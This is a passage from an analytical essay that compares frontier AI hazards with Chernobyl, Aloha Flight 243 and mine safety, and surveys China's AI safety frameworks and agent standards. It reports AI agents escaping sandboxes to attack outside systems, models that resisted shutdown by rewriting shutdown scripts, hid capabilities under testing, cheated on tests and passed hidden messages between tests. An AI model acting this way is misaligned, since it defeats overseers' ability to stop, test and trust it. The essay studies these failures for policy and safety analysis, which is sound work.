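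The designers did tell someone, but the warning doesn't seem to have reached the control room. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the operators were unaware of the effect. A rule introduced after a 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor required them to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods. But according to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. They didn't know that the margin also determined whether the emergency stop would work. The equipment that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

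The operators broke this rule on the night of the accident, probably without knowing what the margin was. Harsher punishment could have corrected their disobedience but not their ignorance.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost about 35 square metres of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The accident killed a flight attendant and injured 65 people, but the pilots landed the plane.

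Boeing had planned for tears in the metal. Its engineers divided the skin into 10-inch panels bordered by straps, so that a crack would turn when it reached a strap and a small flap would open, releasing the air pressure safely. The design could tolerate a crack of up to 40 inches. To test it, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many cycles as they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

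The aircraft that failed was 19 years old, flew in warm, salty air, and had badly bonded panels. Salt water seeped between the sheets of metal, and cracks too small to notice formed along a line of rivets. Engineers had assumed that no such crack could grow to 40 inches between inspections, because they hadn't realised that many tiny cracks in a row could suddenly join into one.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) defines an "epistemic accident" as one that happens because engineers had good reasons to believe something that turned out to be false. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, epistemic accidents are likely to happen again until someone finds the cause, and engineers learn from them. They are also more likely in novel designs. Downer doesn't think better management or more honest staff could prevent them all, because no test can reproduce every condition a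 machine will operate in.

Flight 243 is a less clear example of a hazard nobody understood than Downer suggests. Engineers already knew that some early 737s were prone to cracking, and American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, a finding Downer mentions only in a footnote. The airline replied that it had complied with every official requirement, and few if any penalties followed. Nobody had understood how quickly the cracks could join, but better maintenance might still have caught them, so the accident was partly a failure to deal with a known hazard.

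### Where frontier AI falls

The dangers of frontier AI are similarly mixed. The table sorts some of them by how well anyone understands them.

| Danger | Is the cause understood? | Is there a remedy? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test can reach the internet | Yes | Yes, cut the connection and check that it is cut | Mine gas |
| A thief copies the weights | Yes | Largely, though less so against a capable state | Mine gas |
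| A developer knows of a fault, but the people running the model don't | Yes, by the developer | Tell them, or correct the model | Control rods |
| Agents in separate tests cooperate by leaving one another messages | Partly | Partly, isolate them and read the messages | Control rods |
| A model behaves well in tests and badly in use | Only in outline | None that anyone can rely on | Flight 243 |

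For security and test isolation, the problem is already one of enforcement. Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the faulty sandbox that let Kimi K3 out were both setup mistakes, which developers can prevent without a theory of how models reason. A regulator could require every developer to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before putting a model in it, and an inspector could repeat the check in an afternoon.

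But the inspector's check would have to change as models improve, because a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Methane in a mine doesn't become harder to contain in this way. The rule that a test must be isolated can stay the same, but engineers would have to keep learning what isolation requires.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) had already listed dangers similar to the messages that OpenAI's agents left one another. For a hypothetical AI company, it described an agent that opens unauthorised communication channels and one that stores information in files to preserve it when the company resets the agent's memory. One team at OpenAI also knew about the messages weeks before the managers who needed to know. The case therefore resembles the control rods more than Flight 243, although it happened at a private company in a democracy.

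Much less is known about why models misbehave. Developers understand the general cause. Training rewards outputs that score well, and these can differ from what the developers wanted. Agents that trade tips on cheating in tests are roughly what one would expect from such training. But nobody can predict from the training method which model will cheat, on which task, or how far it will go. Similarly, engineers before 1988 knew that aluminium weakens with use but couldn't say when a particular aircraft would crack.

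### Why there is no agreed failure rate

It is much easier to show by testing that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it won't. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million tasks in a row with no failure. AI developers can at least attempt this because running a model again costs little, whereas Boeing could not realistically have tested three million fuselages until they wore out.

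The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, and Boeing's tests went wrong on the same assumption. Its engineers cut the fuselage with blades because they believed that a broken engine blade would cause the largest tears. The test confirmed their expectations only for that situation. AI developers also face a problem that Boeing did not, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

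Real incidents don't provide a usable failure rate either. Anthropic found three incidents in its logs, or about one in 47,000 test runs, but that figure depends on how many of those runs had an open internet connection by mistake. A model that would attack a real company whenever it had the chance would still look safe if it rarely had one. The figure also combines several models, and it can't show how the next one will behave.

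Governments and companies have tried to set limits anyway. In 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. Most attention has gone to capability thresholds, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. It adds that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range. It recommends leaving a margin of safety, which is sensible, but nobody can say how large the margin should be without an agreed failure rate.

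### Enforcement against learning

China's success with mine gas may be a poor guide to how it would handle a danger like the one on Flight 243, because inspectors can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. Punishment could also make the rule harder to discover, because engineers learn what it should be from people who report something odd.

Concealment did less damage in coal mining than it would in AI. When a mine owner hides a death from a gas explosion, he corrupts the statistics and cheats the family, but engineers already know that methane is dangerous. An AI company that hides an incident may be hiding the only evidence that a danger exists. Missing evidence had a similar effect in 1954, when a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea. Investigators couldn't work out the cause, and a second Comet failed in the same way within four months. They recovered the wreckage and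 discovered metal fatigue around the corners of the square windows only after the second crash.

A government could try to punish people who break known rules or hide accidents while protecting those who report hazards no one foresaw. China has special penalties for covering up mine accidents, but the cover-ups have continued, even at large, legal mines, and victims' families sometimes take part. In AI, the difficulty would be convincing an engineer, before she reports an incident, that she will be protected. A model that escapes its sandbox may have exploited a weakness no one knew about or a setting she forgot to change, and she often won't know which until after she has reported the escape.

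The distinction also weakens part of the case against China. At Tianjin, Xiangshui and the Liushenyu mine, people died because managers ignored existing rules. That is a good reason to worry about Chinese test isolation and data security, where the rules are fairly clear. It is much weaker evidence about failures that would surprise a careful developer. A law-abiding American company has no rules for preventing those failures either, so its better habits protect it less than they would in a chemical plant.

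A hazard that nobody understands can also become a known one. After Flight 243, engineers changed how they inspected ageing aircraft, and by the time Downer wrote, no other aircraft had failed in the same way. Airlines in countries that had never investigated such an accident could adopt the new practice. If American companies run into new AI dangers first and publish what they learn, China could turn the lessons into rules and enforce them quickly. It would lose this advantage of being behind if the leader kept its accidents secret or if models changed before anyone had written the rules.

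### Whether open criticism is decisive

Open scientific criticism should give democracies an advantage with dangers nobody understands, because outsiders can question what insiders take for granted. The investigation of Chernobyl partly supports this.

Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that operators had caused the Chernobyl disaster by violating procedures. They didn't mention the defect in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and didn't try to develop alternatives. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear spokesmen, who wanted to assure their own public that it couldn't happen at home, also endorsed the emphasis on human error. They accepted this convenient explanation even though they had free speech.

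Some analysts kept working on the numbers, however, and found it difficult to reproduce the power surge that the Soviet experts had described. They looked for a missing cause and suggested the control rods. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest this publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. The critics succeeded within about a year because they were free to disagree and because the Soviet delegation had given them detailed reactor data.

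Critics of AI companies can speak freely but often lack data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

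Chinese AI research is more open than Soviet reactor design was. Chinese scientists publish on extreme risks, and some Chinese developers are in one respect more open than their American rivals, because foreign critics can study the weights of a DeepSeek model but not those of a closed American one.

Open criticism in a democracy still covers the conduct of particular companies that would rather keep it quiet, which Chinese publications mostly don't cover. Technical papers about AI risk are no substitute for this. The control-rod effect was already documented in 1984, but the plants needed someone outside the design institute who could ask why nobody had acted on it. Democracies allow such critics but haven't yet given them a right to examine what happens inside an AI company, so for now open criticism is a real advantage but hardly a decisive one.

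### Methods borrowed from reactors and aircraft

AI researchers have started to borrow methods from industries where learning only from disasters would be too dangerous. A safety case, long used for nuclear plants, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an AI agent, one of the smaller claims might be that it can't reach the internet, and another that a person would notice in time if it did.

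The argument is only as good as its list of dangers. According to Mylius, AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but don't describe a systematic way of finding hazards. He recommends a method used in aviation, rail and defence called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
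2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For every command, ask what happens if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each of these errors could come about.

At the third step, analysts studying the RBMK would have asked what happens if an operator orders an emergency stop when nearly all the control rods are withdrawn. At an AI company, they would ask what happens if staff shut an agent down too late. They can treat the model as a closed box, which is useful when nobody understands the inside. The method can also take little staff time. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Looking for those defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial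 concerned the service's reliability, though, not the behaviour of an AI model.

Treating the model as a closed box is also the method's main limitation. An analyst can list an agent's possible bad actions but may not be able to say how likely each one is or whether the list is complete. Mylius argues that a safety case needs a systematic search for hazards to give high assurance, but the search doesn't guarantee it. He cites another researcher's view that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because they would struggle to secure their systems well enough and to rule out that a model is scheming against them.

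The contrast is sharper in aviation software. Kierans and colleagues describe how its main standard requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life, so that auditors can trace what the program is supposed to do. A programmer can point to the lines of code that meet a requirement, but an AI developer can't point to the weights that make a model obey an instruction, because nobody wrote them for that purpose. An aircraft's software also stays the same until someone changes it under supervision, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

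Even in aviation, the calculations don't fully explain the safety record. In a later paper, Downer argued that formulas for predicting a new airframe's reliability can't work in principle, and that the methods that make them work in practice are specific to aviation and hard to use elsewhere. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and they were reluctant to replace aluminium with newer materials because they would have lost decades of experience with how aluminium fails. An American aviation chief told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft took fifty, sixty or seventy years. An AI developer could imitate some of this caution by keeping a model in service for years and changing it gradually, but its competitors would overtake it.

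## What China has done about frontier AI so far

Since 2024, Chinese officials have written about AI that escapes human control, and by late 2026 they were drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents. This evidence concerns AI itself, so it should count for more than any comparison with mines or airlines. But most of it is official documents, which show more about what worries regulators than how engineers behave.

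### Three versions in three years

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official account of AI risk. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes it under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, suggests that updating the framework annually helps the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

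TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, released on 9 September 2024, already contained a loss-of-control scenario. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee couldn't rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and then compete with humans for control.

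Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the first version's structure but classified the risks in more detail and introduced principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The loss-of-control scenario now began with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The committee also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

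The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, includes a box on incidents that have already happened. It reports that some models refused an order to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script, while others noticed that they were being tested and hid what they could do. It also describes models breaking out of test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee names no company, but the last item closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The committee concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests are valid. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether this goes beyond what they can foresee and control.

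OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack less than eight weeks earlier, so Chinese regulators could add the danger to their guidance without a similar accident happening in China first.

The framework covers more than safety. Its opening principles make promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and ask regulators to tolerate new technology and leave room for mistakes. It lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software among the risks inherent in AI. A 2026 commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews points out this item and others that American lists lack, such as threats to the state's ideological security. TC260 evidently intended the framework partly for foreign readers, since it also published the whole text in English, ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House.

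The committee writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of an open-source model, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. Chinese developers are the main promoters of such models, so this criticism is awkward for Chinese companies, which gives it some credibility. The committee also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly check them.

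Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, used a "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the worst that AI could do, and proposed safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Drexel and Kelley applied the same comparison to China. One student's article is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks, but it does suggest that the subject isn't taboo.

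*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of loss of control in the Chinese literature on AI. Writers usually define control and treat its absence as loss of control. That is too vague for an inspector, who would need to know how far an AI agent may depart from its instructions before the company has to stop it.

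### Which rules are binding

The framework is guidance, not law, and none of its clauses carries a penalty. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News's *AI safety governance, upgraded again!* (2026) that regulators can measure companies against it and that following it voluntarily may win customers' trust. A company that ignored it would therefore still be taking a risk.

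| Rule | Status | Body responsible | Does it cover a model that a company uses only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | CAC, with other ministries | No, unless the company offers it to the public |
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | TC260, under the CAC | As advice |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy document | CAC, economic planning agency, industry ministry | In general terms |
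| Standards for connecting agents, June 2026 | Guidance, some parts may become compulsory | Market regulator | Not their main purpose |
| Safety standard for agents, in drafting | Binding once in force | CAC | Probably not |

China's AI agent policy of 8 May 2026 shows how easily a goal can look like a requirement. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes it as guidelines from three government bodies, meant to support the "AI Plus" campaign. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says the rules require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

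The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism published with a translation, includes that phrase in a list of technologies to develop. The passage also calls for research on how to build agents and for better tools to test and run them. It sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't name anyone who must comply. Lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq also call the text a policy document, but they see it as a sign of where regulation is heading.

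The policy still goes beyond content control. It lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Under the policy, users should also know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. Its basic principles make safety a minimum requirement from research to use. Drexel and Kelley's 2023 description of Chinese AI rules as mostly about obedience, competitiveness and censorship no longer covers all of these provisions.

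### A compulsory standard for agents

The most important new rule is a mandatory national standard for AI agents that doesn't exist yet. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) ordered its drafting on 27 June 2026, under the official English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". Chinese law bars companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one could keep an unsafe agent off the market. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

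The drafters have 18 months, until the end of December 2027, and the standard will take effect only after that. The agents on sale by then will probably differ a good deal from today's. A binding standard usually can't be revised every year, as the safety frameworks are.

The order covers 29 standards, with AI agents listed first, heated tobacco second, and hedge trimmers, woodworking saws and electric wheelchairs further down. China uses such standards to regulate hazards that engineers understand, and the method suits parts of agent safety. A laboratory can check whether an agent reads files it has no permission to read, much as it can check whether a saw has a guard, but it can't so easily check whether the agent will behave differently after the test.

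*World's first mandatory national standard for agent safety formally launched* (Yi, 2026) reports that the standard will focus on products and services for the public. Yi lists the main dangers as information leaks, loss of control over permissions, tool misuse and departures from what the user intended. The drafters want to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, and the standard is meant to provide a legal basis for supervision and market access.

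A focus on public products would leave out some of the most dangerous systems, such as the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The new standard would probably not cover a Chinese company with a similar model, and the 2023 measures on generative AI already do not. Three bodies lead the drafting: a state electronics standards institute, the national cyber emergency centre, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that also develops AI. They should know the technology well, but China Mobile has a commercial interest in a standard it can meet.

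### Identity codes and other smaller rules

Several smaller measures came out within weeks of the order. *National standards for connecting AI agents published* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, describes seven standards for how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. The market regulator plans to make the rules on identity codes compulsory eventually. By 21 July officials had issued more than 2,000 of these codes, which a later etnet report compares to digital identity cards.

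If such codes were widely used, a victim could find out whose agent had entered its systems, which Hugging Face couldn't do in July. But this works only if the agent presents its code, and an agent that has broken out of a test is unlikely to do that unless networks block any agent without one.

Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* records guidelines of 1 July for organisations that install or use AI agents. At the end of that month the committee, known as TC260, asked for comments on a draft standard for interactions between agents. The draft recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). An appendix to the third safety framework covers the management of agents. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system,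 because each agent receives an identity and as few powers as possible, a person approves its risky actions, and its operator cancels its passwords when the agent is taken out of use.

The technology site DoNews reported in October that the industry ministry had consulted on planned standards for AI safety governance and agent interfaces. The newest step is a national plan for information technology covering 2026 to 2030. The law scholar Zhao Jingwu wrote in *Allocating cybersecurity duties for AI agents sensibly* (Legal Daily, 4 December 2026) that the plan calls for the assessment and filing of agents and of models that run on personal devices.

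Filing could matter more than most of the guidance, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already runs a compulsory register for generative AI and knows how to refuse applicants. Zhao worries that a runaway agent can search for weaknesses without tiring while defenders still rely on people. Officials haven't written the rules that will determine whether the CAC asks about that risk or mostly about political content.

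A general AI law is further away. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into such a law, which suggests a finished draft wasn't close.

### What the state has stopped or delayed

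In 2023 Chinese companies delayed launching their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. They released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The state made an important industry wait even though Chinese companies were anxious to catch up with ChatGPT.

But the rules they were waiting for were largely about what chatbots might say. CNA's article is about AI escaping human control, yet it uses this case as its example of a Chinese delay and gives none in which officials held back a model because of what it might do. The state can also act quickly on agents when it wants to. Just over two weeks before the May policy, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal, though that decision was about who owned the company rather than how its agents behaved.

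Officials have also rejected the idea of a general slowdown. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called in September for the industry to pace itself, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times described Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". A foreign ministry spokesman warned against fearmongering. Meanwhile, the government was pressing every industry to adopt AI.

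Chinese officials could reasonably distrust a slowdown that their main rivals had proposed without consulting them. Still, a government that believed, as Tegmark does, that the race leads to suicide would probably have responded differently. The Chinese government also attributes part of the danger to American models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that month that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber threatened China's critical infrastructure. But on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems, without limiting the warning to foreign ones.

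China hasn't adopted Anthropic's proposal to place independent monitors inside AI companies either. Its standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, and outside experts are expected to test open models. But companies apparently don't have to let assessors into their laboratories.

### What Chinese developers have promised and published

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that promised in 2024 to define intolerable risks and publish their policies by February 2025. In March 2025, the American non-profit METR listed 12 companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024 that covered adversarial testing of their models. Signing a commitment takes little effort, and outsiders can't easily tell what companies did as a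 result.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, has graded Chinese and American companies on the same measures in its AI Safety Index, including risk assessment, safety policies, governance and information sharing. The grades below are from the July and December 2025 editions.

| Company | Country | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ |
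| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | C− | C |
| xAI | United States | D | D |
| Z.ai | China | F | D |
| Meta | United States | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not graded | D− |

The largest gap in December was between the top three companies and everyone else. Those three were all American or partly American, which supports the view that Chinese practice is worse. But Meta scored 1.10 out of a possible 4.3 and DeepSeek 1.02, a difference far too small to attribute to the form of government. No company in either edition scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control.

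The index also relies heavily on what companies publish. Its July edition cautioned that Chinese companies have less of a tradition of self-regulation and sharing information, and less need for either because the state already regulates them. A low grade could mean that a company does little testing, or that it does a lot but doesn't disclose it. The grades also describe the companies as they were in 2025, before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and the government issued its agent rules.

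DeepSeek's researchers described their safety tests of R1 in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and found it much safer with DeepSeek's own filtering system added. The filters don't come with the weights, so the tests were most reassuring about the version that DeepSeek runs itself.

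In a more recent DeepSeek paper, the chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to a column in The Korea Times. This is evidence that concern about agents has reached the top of a leading Chinese company, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has delayed anything. The same column cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, far too many for a few careful laboratories to set the standard for everyone.

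### Tests by Chinese researchers

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published one of the broadest Chinese safety evaluations. It tested 18 Chinese and American models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-copying, and collusion between models.

They set two thresholds. A model that crossed the yellow line, an early warning, needed stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If a model crossed the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. The second rule is notable because it would require a developer to give something up, although the laboratory could not enforce it.

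| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-copying, deception | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Manipulation of people | Most models above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers couldn't rule out that most models were above the yellow line |
| All dangers | No model crossed a red line |

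A year after the researchers found that no model had crossed even the early-warning line for cyberattacks, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The tests may have been accurate for the models of 2025, but they would have badly misled anyone who relied on them in 2026.

The laboratory issued an updated report in February 2026 that covered five dangers instead of seven and used more complicated cyberattack scenarios. It also tested how agents get worse as they expand their own memory and tools, and whether a model can copy itself when resources are short. These tests are closer to the failures of that summer. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is newer, but it measured what the model could do in a cyberattack rather than how carefully Moonshot had built it.

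China has no clear equivalent of the British institute that helped carry out that assessment. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing bodies that Chinese universities and research institutes presented in Paris in February 2025. Much of its purpose is to represent China in discussions abroad. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and declared it established a year later. Geopolitechs expected it to take over CnAISDA's role in those discussions. Neither body is known to have the power to hold back a Chinese model.

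### Why so few Chinese incidents are known

Chinese companies may have disclosed few serious incidents because they are careful, because they keep quiet, or because their models aren't yet capable enough to cause many. Each explanation favours one side of the argument, and the low count alone doesn't show which is correct.

The third deserves more attention than it gets. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If that gap held, a Chinese company would have a model comparable to the one behind the July attack in about February 2027, and in November 2026 at the earliest. People began to remark on the absence of a similar Chinese accident before one would have been expected. The delay might be even longer, because the estimate is based on public models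 and OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased one.

The seven-month gap is an average over many abilities, however. In August, Kimi K3 could get out of a sandbox, although it was significantly worse at cyberattacks than the leading models. The Korea Times column cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China has made more progress on self-improving AI than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If she is right, some of the apparent gap exists because people in the West have overlooked Chinese work.

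Huawei chairman Eric Xu doubted that Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, so he said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He also acknowledged the need for balance.

Xu's remark is partly sensible, since engineers learn about a hazard mostly by encountering it. But Chinese regulators can also learn from accidents in America, and the third safety framework shows that they already do. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it would profit from the faster development that Xu recommended. His remark fits the race argument better than it fits Tegmark's, because he treats risk as something a company encounters by catching up, not as a reason to stay behind.

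### What the three views predicted

| View | What it predicted for China | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accident record is a warning | Hurried development, rules mainly about content, little disclosure | Innovation as first priority, low grades in 2025, few known incidents | Three frameworks on loss of control, a binding standard for agents on the way |
| A state bent on control is cautious | Limits on AI that nobody can control, even at a cost | Official warnings since 2024, delays in 2023 | The delays were over content, and officials reject a slowdown |
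| The race and the technology matter more | Similar conduct by companies under similar pressure, first accidents at the frontier | The American accidents of 2026, similar grades for Meta and DeepSeek | The higher grades of the three leaders, who face as much pressure as anyone |

Several of these observations fit more than one view. A government that puts innovation first could be reckless or just afraid of losing the race. The small number of known incidents fits all three views. The warnings about loss of control follow most directly from Tegmark's argument, but we would also expect them under the race argument, because officials in any country start to worry when AI agents break into real companies.

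The direct evidence counts against the strongest form of Drexel and Kelley's claim. A government whose AI rules were only for show wouldn't need to draft a binding standard for agents or admit that flaws in open-source models can't be fixed in every copy. The evidence counts less against Drexel's later position, that behaviour is deficient despite the rules, because behaviour is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe.

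Tegmark's prediction remains unconfirmed. It would be better tested if the CAC refused to register a popular agent because it ignored orders to stop, or if the new standard were extended to models that companies use internally. Either step would disadvantage a Chinese company for the sake of control over AI behaviour. The race argument has held up fairly well so far, but partly because little of it is specific to China.

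### Russia and the Gulf states

There is very little comparable evidence about other authoritarian states. Russia's best-known models come from the state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex. Neither company is among the world's leading developers, and sanctions limit their access to advanced chips. Little is known about what Russian military and intelligence agencies do with foreign models, whether open or stolen.

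In the United Arab Emirates, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi has released the open-weight Falcon models. The Emirati technology group G42 was one of 12 companies on METR's 2025 list of those with published frontier safety policies, and its policy covers biological and cyber risks. The list therefore included a company from an authoritarian state, but none from China. G42 depends on American chips and has Microsoft as an investor, so pressure from its partners may explain the policy better than its home government does. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, which also relies on American chips. The conditions the US government attaches to these chips are mainly meant to keep them out of China, and they give foreigners no general right to learn about accidents in the data centres that use them.
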